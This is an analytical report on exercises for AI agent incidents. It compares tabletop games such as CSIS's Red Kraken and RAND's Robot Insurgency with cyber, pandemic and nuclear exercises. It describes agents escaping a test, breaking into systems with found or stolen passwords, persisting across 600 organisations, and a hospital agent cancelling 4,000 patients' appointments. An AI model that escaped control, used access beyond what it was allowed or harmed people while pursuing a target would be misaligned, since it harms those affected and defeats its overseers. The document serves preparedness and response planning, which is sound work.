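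In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and is open-weight, so people can download it and run it themselves. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

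Players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous FlowGPT was. They thought it was more useful to give the organisations most at risk specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or say nothing.

The public funding was a clever part of the scenario, because acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging something it considered a national asset. Organisers could use the same conflict in an exercise about escaped agents by making the agents' developer a company whose data centres the government had helped pay for. Officials would then have a reason to accept reassurances that they ought to check.

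### The war game for US lawmakers

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, members of two House committees played a war game about China and Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, organised it. Lawmakers from both parties played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played China, drawing on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations.

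The game was set in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were parts of the transport system, such as ports and freight rail, and five were weaknesses associated with AI, such as prompt injection and the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

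CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes three moves. The lawmakers first spread their tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. They then protected the main transport sites, so the agent kept attacking ports but also began attacking logistics software and IT suppliers. In the last move, the agent attacked the data that AI systems used to schedule cargo, which the lawmakers had left undefended.

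CSIS says the adaptive agent made the game more realistic. It probably did, but the rules also favoured an attacker that could respond to the lawmakers' choices. Suppose each side had 50 tokens and the lawmakers put five on each of ten targets. An attacker who saw this could put eight tokens on each of six targets and win all six, with two tokens left over. If the lawmakers instead put ten tokens on each of five targets, the attacker could win the other five with 15 tokens.

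A very simple program could find these moves, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent understands Chinese strategy. CSIS could repeat the game with a program that always attacks the weakest target and see whether the lawmakers notice a difference.

The players also used authority in the game that they don't have in office. Members of Congress write the laws that govern the response to a cyberattack, but they don't run it. CSIS therefore recommends that Congress renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for a longer period and test draft laws against AI opponents. It suggests working with think tanks such as CSIS on this, so it has an interest in the method's success.

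Some AI exercises don't involve an AI incident. In April 2026, the US Army invited 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Its purpose was to speed up the use of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft attended as suppliers of possible defences.

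### What AI companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately rehearsing what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause could be agents escaping from a test or a person misusing a model that is already available.

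The planning is mainly about politics. The companies expect the public and Congress to turn against them, and they want to influence the laws that would follow. According to Curi, the work focuses on educating members of Congress. It is reasonable for a company to prepare for a backlash, but the backlash would start after the company's chance to limit the damage had passed.

OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies may also practise stopping their agents, and they would have good security reasons not to publish the details. But without those details, customers and governments can't tell whether the practice goes beyond discussion.

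The US agencies' advice to run drills may change this, but the practices in their October guidance are voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) counts ten of these practices. Public accounts of a government drill on escaped agents since July 2026 are hard to find. An agency could have held one in private, and Cyber Storm X might have included AI agents if CISA held it in the autumn as planned.

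### Comparison with the cyber exercises

The table compares these exercises with the two main cyber series. "Real decision-makers" means people who would hold the same authority in a real incident.

| Exercise | Live systems or talk | Attacker that responds | Real decision-makers | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm | Real procedures, simulated attack | Only if exercise control improvises | Many, playing their own roles | Full report |
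| Locked Shields | Live systems | Yes, within a plan | Few, since the country is fictional | Announcements and research papers |
| CISA's AI exercises | Talk | Not disclosed | Some company and government staff | Playbook and scenarios |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Talk | No | A few | Full report |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Talk | Partly, as people played China | Not stated | Short summary |
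| European exercises | Talk | No sign of one | Senior officials, playing ministers | Full report |
| Red Kraken | Talk, with tokens | Yes, an AI agent | Lawmakers, playing the government | Short article |
| AI companies' rehearsals | Talk, at least at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Company executives | None |

AI exercises fall furthest short of the cyber series in their use of live systems. The attacker in Red Kraken adapted, but it moved tokens and never had to break into a computer. The lawmakers also defended ports by assigning tokens to them, so they couldn't discover that a defence they had chosen didn't work.

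The gap between cyber and AI exercises is narrower in their published reports. CISA describes in detail how it planned and ran Cyber Storm in 2024, and Smith and colleagues clearly state who played, what the players knew and which findings came from only one or two runs. Other organisers could easily do the same. Adding a page that lists the players' roles, the time they had and the decisions they made would greatly improve most of the shorter accounts.

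### What organisers have borrowed from cyber exercises

AI exercises have mostly borrowed from discussion-based formats, with facilitators, assigned roles and scenarios that worsen with each turn. RAND based its two-turn format on its own older "Day After" exercises, so AI exercises that resemble cyber exercises weren't always modeled on them.

RAND limited each run to two hours and required no preparation from players so that it could repeat the exercise with many different groups. Smith and colleagues wanted this variety because nobody knows exactly what an AI crisis would look like. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes it as a source of structured feedback for a policy area that is still largely speculative.

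RAND's exercise format takes much less time and staff than a large cyber exercise. Cyber Shield 2026, a National Guard exercise in which people attacked a simulated electricity network, took more than a year of planning and 300 support staff. By contrast, RAND held all four runs of Robot Insurgency over two months. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's use of the same format for a scenario about AI and biological threats. Researchers can compare several runs to see whether a finding depends on one talkative group, which is very difficult with an exercise held every two years.

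CISA relied on discussion for a different reason. Its 2024 exercises focused mainly on sharing information and improving response plans, and people can make progress on both by talking. CSIS wanted an adaptive opponent because an attacker can learn what the defender values from every defensive choice. CSIS recommends that CISA, the intelligence agencies and others use AI opponents too.

Organisers have left out most of the methods that would test people's speed or skill. In the published accounts, no participant defends a working network, searches for copies of an agent, or gives an order that an engineer then has to carry out. RAND's exercise jumps a week between turns, so it is impossible to tell whether a faster decision would have helped. RAND's reasons for using a light format explain some of these gaps, but not why no organiser has published an exercise in which a developer has to stop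 its own agents.

The most likely explanation is that think tanks and government agencies ran the published exercises, while AI developers have the agents, the records and the means to shut the agents down. A think tank can invite officials to a two-hour meeting much more easily than it can persuade an AI company to interrupt a training run while outsiders watch.

A tabletop exercise could include one real task. When a player says "we would call the company", the facilitator could hand over a phone and give the player 20 minutes to reach someone who can say which of the company's agents are running. The company, a developer that had agreed to take part, would answer on its normal emergency line.

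## How cyber exercises compare with pandemic and nuclear exercises

Governments also rehearse for pandemics and nuclear war, and some AI agent incidents might resemble those crises more than a cyberattack. Agents that spread through many countries could cause shortages and disrupt daily life for months, as a pandemic does. If one government suspected another of sending them, its leaders might have to decide whether to retaliate, the kind of decision practised in nuclear exercises.

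### Two pandemic exercises

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion functional exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of bird flu home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Play began 47 days after that case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

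HHS was supposed to lead the federal response, but it had no way to assign work to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. The report also found that American factories couldn't make enough vaccines, masks or needles, and that other countries would compete for the same imports. The report is dated January 2020, so HHS had almost no time to act on it before Covid-19 caused a real shortage of masks.

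Exercise Cygnus ran in the UK from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part, mostly from their usual workplaces. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The exercise was set in week seven of the response to a flu that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them.

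### Two nuclear exercises

Proud Prophet was a secret American war game that several hundred people played on 12 days over seven weeks, starting in June 1983. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted after-action report, so *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, relies mainly on participants' recollections and press reports.

American officials and analysts played the Soviet Union and were free to choose their moves. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the most senior US military officer, secretly made the main American decisions, while two stand-ins played their parts in public. The game began with a biological attack on Bonn, then the capital of West Germany. Both sides went on to use nuclear weapons, though neither had wanted a nuclear war, and half a billion people died in the simulation.

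Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise for headquarters staff that ran from 7 to 11 November. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes NATO's summary of it and US Air Force reports. Staff practised the change from conventional to nuclear war, including how to ask political leaders for permission to use nuclear weapons. The enemy, called Orange, followed a script. Small groups in Washington and London, along with the staff directing the exercise, played the political leaders.

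### An opponent that responds

In both Able Archer and Proud Prophet, NATO tried limited nuclear strikes and the enemy kept fighting. The enemy's response in Able Archer was scripted, so it gave no evidence about whether limited strikes would work, but this mattered little because the exercise was about procedures. In Proud Prophet, the people playing the Soviet Union decided to hit back harder, which was evidence against the American plan, provided they understood Soviet thinking. According to one participant, Weinberger and Vessey rejected the early use of nuclear weapons as a result.

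A virus makes no decisions, but people can slow its spread. In Crimson Contagion, the outbreak stayed in the phase of rising cases for all four days, so a good decision on the first day could hardly have made the last day easier.

Despite the limits on its Red Team, Locked Shields is the best model for an AI agent incident on this point because its attackers can change their methods during play. I would put Proud Prophet second, ahead of Cyber Storm, because its opponents responded to political and military decisions. That would be useful if a rival government tried to exploit an AI emergency.

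### Speed

Agents can take over systems within hours, as they did at Hugging Face, and GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that AI is making attacks faster in general. Cyber exercises are the best preparation for such fast attacks, particularly exercises that run in real time.

Both pandemic exercises skipped the first weeks of the emergency. That makes sense if the organisers want to know how hospitals would cope at the peak, but it would remove the hardest part of many AI agent incidents. If an exercise based on OpenAI's escape also began on day 47, counting from the first unsanctioned message on 12 May, play would start on 28 June, the day after the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. Players would read about the two missed warnings in their briefing, so the exercise wouldn't test whether they would have noticed them.

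The decisions in the nuclear exercise Able Archer were fairly slow, despite such exercises' reputation for speed. NATO's commander asked to use nuclear weapons on the morning of 8 November, the stand-ins for political leaders agreed that evening, and the simulated strikes followed the next morning. The second round took about a day and a half. A real missile attack could leave leaders only minutes to decide. But in an exercise about such an attack, leaders would practise one enormous decision, whereas responders to an AI agent incident have to make dozens of smaller ones.

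### An unknown source

In an AI agent incident, the source of the agents determines who can switch them off, whereas doctors can treat flu patients without knowing where the virus came from.

The players in Crimson Contagion and Cygnus knew they were dealing with flu, and Able Archer's players knew they were fighting Orange. In Proud Prophet, NATO needed four days to find out who was behind the attack on Bonn, though there was one obvious suspect, which had an army on the border. The suspects in an AI agent incident could include criminals, several governments and every company that tests powerful agents.

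Cyber Storm is the best fit for fast-moving AI incidents because its players see only their own part of the attack. An AI version would still need to allow for the possibility that nobody intended an attack.

### Who can stop the agents

Governments own nuclear weapons and the systems for controlling them. In a pandemic, they rely on companies for supplies and on hospitals for much of their information, but officials can close schools and decide who gets a vaccine first. In an AI agent incident, private companies are likely to hold the agents, the computers they run on and most of the evidence. Cyber exercises are the best template because their participants already practise responding to incidents that governments can't resolve alone.

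Crimson Contagion is still worth studying for the problems it exposed inside government. HHS and FEMA, the emergency management agency, each sent briefings for senior leaders to the White House, and participants weren't sure which were official. The same could easily happen if CISA and the FBI each counted the companies that AI agents had broken into. Organisers could test for this by giving the two agencies different reports, then asking the White House players how many victims there are.

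### Harm that nobody can reverse

Cyber exercises mostly deal with damage that people can repair, often from a backup. Most AI agent incidents so far have also caused repairable damage, although data theft cannot be undone.

A worse incident could involve deaths at a chemical plant, or copies of a model's weights on servers that no government can find. Leaders could also do permanent harm themselves, by cutting the power to a data centre without knowing that a hospital depends on it, or by attacking servers in another country that turn out to be unrelated.

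Proud Prophet is the best model for these decisions because play continued after the first nuclear strike, so the players had to deal with the consequences. Able Archer ended on schedule on the morning of the second round of strikes, before anyone had to do so. War Room criticises the habit of ending exercises at the decisive point. An AI exercise that ended with an order to attack a foreign data centre would have the same fault. Organisers could add another day that starts with a list of the innocent customers who lost their systems.

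### Senior players

There is no sign that a president or prime minister played in either of these two nuclear exercises, although such exercises seem the obvious way to practise decisions by heads of government. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said that the president and other leaders stayed out of Able Archer to avoid alarming the Soviet Union. Weinberger didn't remember this, and NATO's historian told Jones that nobody had ever planned to involve national leaders.

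Cygnus is the most useful example for a large AI agent incident. The health secretary chaired one meeting of COBR, and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired another the next day. Officials passed the results of the first meeting down to the other players, who had to act on them before the second. Ministers in an AI emergency would need this link to the people doing the work, because most of what they knew would come from companies. Cyber Storm has a similar reporting chain, but the 2024 edition was too short to test its top level.

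However, Cygnus's planners fixed the times of the COBR meetings in advance. In an AI incident, agents could keep spreading before the next scheduled meeting, so organisers of AI exercises should let events force ministers to meet early.

Weinberger's secret role is also worth copying in some company exercises. He thought players would behave differently if they knew he was playing, and he also worried about leaks. If an AI developer's staff know that the chief executive is playing, they may wait for the chief executive's opinion on every shutdown. A stand-in could receive the chief executive's instructions privately, so that staff would be arguing with someone less intimidating.

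### Shortages and months of public measures

Pandemic exercises include planning for shortages. In Crimson Contagion, HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as a new flu strain appeared, and states asked why federal officials had refused their requests for supplies. Cyber exercises often reveal that experts are overworked, but players rarely have to decide which victims should go without help.

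Cygnus also shows how an exercise can hide a shortage. Eight of England's 38 local emergency groups took part, and they relied on specialists in subjects such as managing large numbers of deaths. In a real pandemic, all 38 groups might need the same specialists, and Public Health England doubted that the specialists could support that many. An AI exercise with three victims could hide a similar shortage if all three call the only forensic team that understands the agents' records. Exercise control could easily fix this by telling players that 40 other companies are ahead of them in the queue.

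Public behaviour is harder to simulate. Players in Cygnus considered mass burials and withholding some treatment, but they relied on untested assumptions about how people would react. The Cygnus report suggests that the lack of rolling news coverage may have contributed to this. In Crimson Contagion, states closed schools at different times, which confused participants. If AI agents had made online banking unsafe for six weeks, governments would similarly have to decide how much cash people could withdraw and whether every region should follow the same rules.

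Pandemic exercises are therefore the better model for rationing and public measures, but the way officials communicate in them would need to change. In Crimson Contagion, senior officials successfully met online to avoid spreading the virus, but in an AI agent incident they might not be able to trust the network they used to meet.

Cyber Storm and Locked Shields offer much more experience of getting countries to work together than the pandemic exercises Crimson Contagion and Cygnus. In both pandemic exercises the virus crossed borders, but HHS's summary of who took part in Crimson Contagion lists no foreign governments, and Cygnus was for organisations in the UK. A country can still learn from these exercises how to cope with a problem that arrives from abroad.

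### Signals between rivals

The two sides in Proud Prophet used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other. The after-action report observed that signals one side thought "simple and clear" were hard for the other to understand.

Rivals in an AI emergency would have a similar problem. Suppose agents from an American laboratory enter the Chinese electricity network, and Washington tells Beijing that nobody sent them. This could be true, but a government that had sent them would say the same. An exercise could put the two governments in separate rooms and let the American players offer evidence, such as the agents' instructions and the time of the shutdown order. The Chinese players would have to decide what would convince them, and the American players would learn how many commercial secrets they had to reveal. Cyber exercises seldom include anything like this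 because the countries taking part are usually allies.

An exercise can also send a signal by accident. Historians still disagree about whether Able Archer made Soviet leaders fear a real attack. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that it didn't. East German military officials knew the outline of the script beforehand, and several senior Soviet officers later said that nobody had expected a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, supports the opposite view. It cites a presidential advisory board's review, completed about six years after the exercise, which found "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried.

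The East German documents are better evidence of what Warsaw Pact officials believed at the time than an American review could be, but they don't show what every Soviet commander thought. According to both accounts, some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert. Those alerts are reason enough for governments to tell their rivals in advance when they will rehearse disconnecting foreign networks or attacking servers abroad.

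### First test: a contained breach

A hypothetical incident shows how much of this an ordinary company needs. An AI developer is testing whether its agents can prepare tax returns. One of them finds a working password and enters a payroll company's systems, where it copies the records of 3,000 employees. The payroll company notices nine hours later, the developer stops the agents the same evening, and nobody else is affected.

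A cyber exercise fits this incident in every respect. The two companies have to find each other, compare evidence and work out which passwords to cancel. A pandemic exercise set in week seven would begin after the incident was over, and the incident requires no presidential decision of the kind a nuclear exercise rehearses. The only lasting harm is data theft, which ordinary cyber exercises already cover. A developer with one day a year for exercises should use it to practise for a breach like this one, because such breaches are likely to be much more common than global emergencies.

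### Second test: agents that persist in many countries

In the second invented incident, agents have spread to 600 organisations in 30 countries, including banks, telephone companies and medical equipment suppliers. Some copies run on servers that criminals have rented out. When responders remove the agents from one organisation, the agents sometimes return using passwords they took from another. Two governments suspect a third government of helping the agents. After a month, the agents are still active.

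Somani and colleagues warn that failures of advanced AI models could cause widespread disruption to essential services and infrastructure, so governments have reason to prepare for such disruption even though it hasn't happened. The table shows which type of exercise is the best template for each incident.

| Point | Contained breach | Agents in many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent that responds | Cyber | Cyber |
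| Speed | Cyber | Cyber at first, then pandemic |
| Unknown source | Cyber | Cyber |
| Who can stop the agents | Cyber | Cyber |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | Cyber | Nuclear |
| Senior players | Cyber | Pandemic |
| Shortages and public measures | Hardly relevant | Pandemic |
| Countries working together | Hardly relevant | Cyber |
| Signals between rivals | Hardly relevant | Nuclear |

Cyber exercises still do best in most of the rows for the second incident, but counting rows is misleading because a three-day cyber exercise would cover the first few days well and leave out most of what followed.

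Suppose there are 40 capable response teams and each needs five days to clean one organisation. Cleaning all 600 would take 75 days, even if the agents never returned. Somebody would have to decide whether a bank or a maker of dialysis machines should wait until the third month, a kind of decision that players in a pandemic exercise would recognise.

They would also recognise the problem of reinfection. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Here it could mean the number of further organisations that agents reach from each one they have compromised. If 100 organisations are compromised at the start and R stays below 1, the eventual total is

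100 ÷ (1 − R)

The agents would eventually reach 500 organisations with an R of 0.8, but only 200 with an R of 0.5. If R were 1 or more, the total would keep growing until the agents ran out of organisations they could enter. An order for everyone to change their passwords could therefore greatly reduce the spread without removing any agents from machines, much as closing schools can slow an epidemic without curing anybody. These totals count an organisation again each time the agents return to it, so the number of different victims would be somewhat lower.

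The nuclear exercises become useful if the two suspicious governments consider attacking the third. Their leaders would need to practise explaining themselves to a rival that doesn't believe them, and to see what happens after a mistake.

I would still run a cyber exercise first, even for this incident, because governments may never have to ration response teams if companies can find and stop the agents in the first week. Pandemic and nuclear exercises are better preparation for what happens if companies fail to do this. A country that has rehearsed only the first week will have to improvise its response after that.

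### Does a cyber exercise narrow the scenario?

One objection to using cyber exercises at all is that they teach people to see every AI incident as a network intrusion. Players who have spent years looking for stolen passwords may overlook an agent that causes harm with access it is supposed to have.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA builds explicitly on existing cybersecurity standards. That is sensible because many of the agents' escapes were break-ins, but it gives some reason to worry, since NIST's own work on incident management covers misuse and malfunction as well. Japan AISI considers existing frameworks inadequate for AI and suggests also assessing whether staff can observe and contain an AI system.

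Cygnus is an example of a narrow scenario. In an October 2020 statement, a British minister acknowledged that the exercise wasn't designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Four years after Cygnus, the country was dealing with a coronavirus, and preventing transmission was one of the government's main problems.

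But the same statement also gives an argument for narrow exercises. Work that followed Cygnus included a draft bill for a flu pandemic, and ministers said this gave them proposals they could quickly adapt. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says its pandemic plans took forward actions on all 22 of the exercise's recommendations. Ministers had an interest in defending their preparations in 2020, and acting on a recommendation isn't the same as solving the problem. Still, it was probably more useful to have a plan for a different disease than to have no plan.

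The usual reply to the objection is that organisers can add other effects to a cyber exercise. Cyber Storm already includes empty shelves and worried reporters, and organisers could as easily write an inject in which an AI agent makes unauthorised payments. This works only if the people who understand those effects take part.

Suppose a hospital's managers tell the AI agent that handles appointments to reduce empty slots. The agent cancels the appointments of 4,000 patients who have missed one before and gives the slots to people who are more likely to turn up. It uses its own account, so the security team finds no intruder and no malicious software. A doctor might notice within a day that the sickest patients had disappeared from the list, but a cyber exercise might not include any doctors.

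The objection therefore supports choosing the harm before the players, but it is a weak reason to abandon cyber exercises. Organisers could also measure how much the label matters by giving the hospital scenario to ten teams as a "cyber exercise" and to ten similar teams as an "appointments problem". They would then time how long each team looks for an intruder before somebody asks what the agent was told to do.
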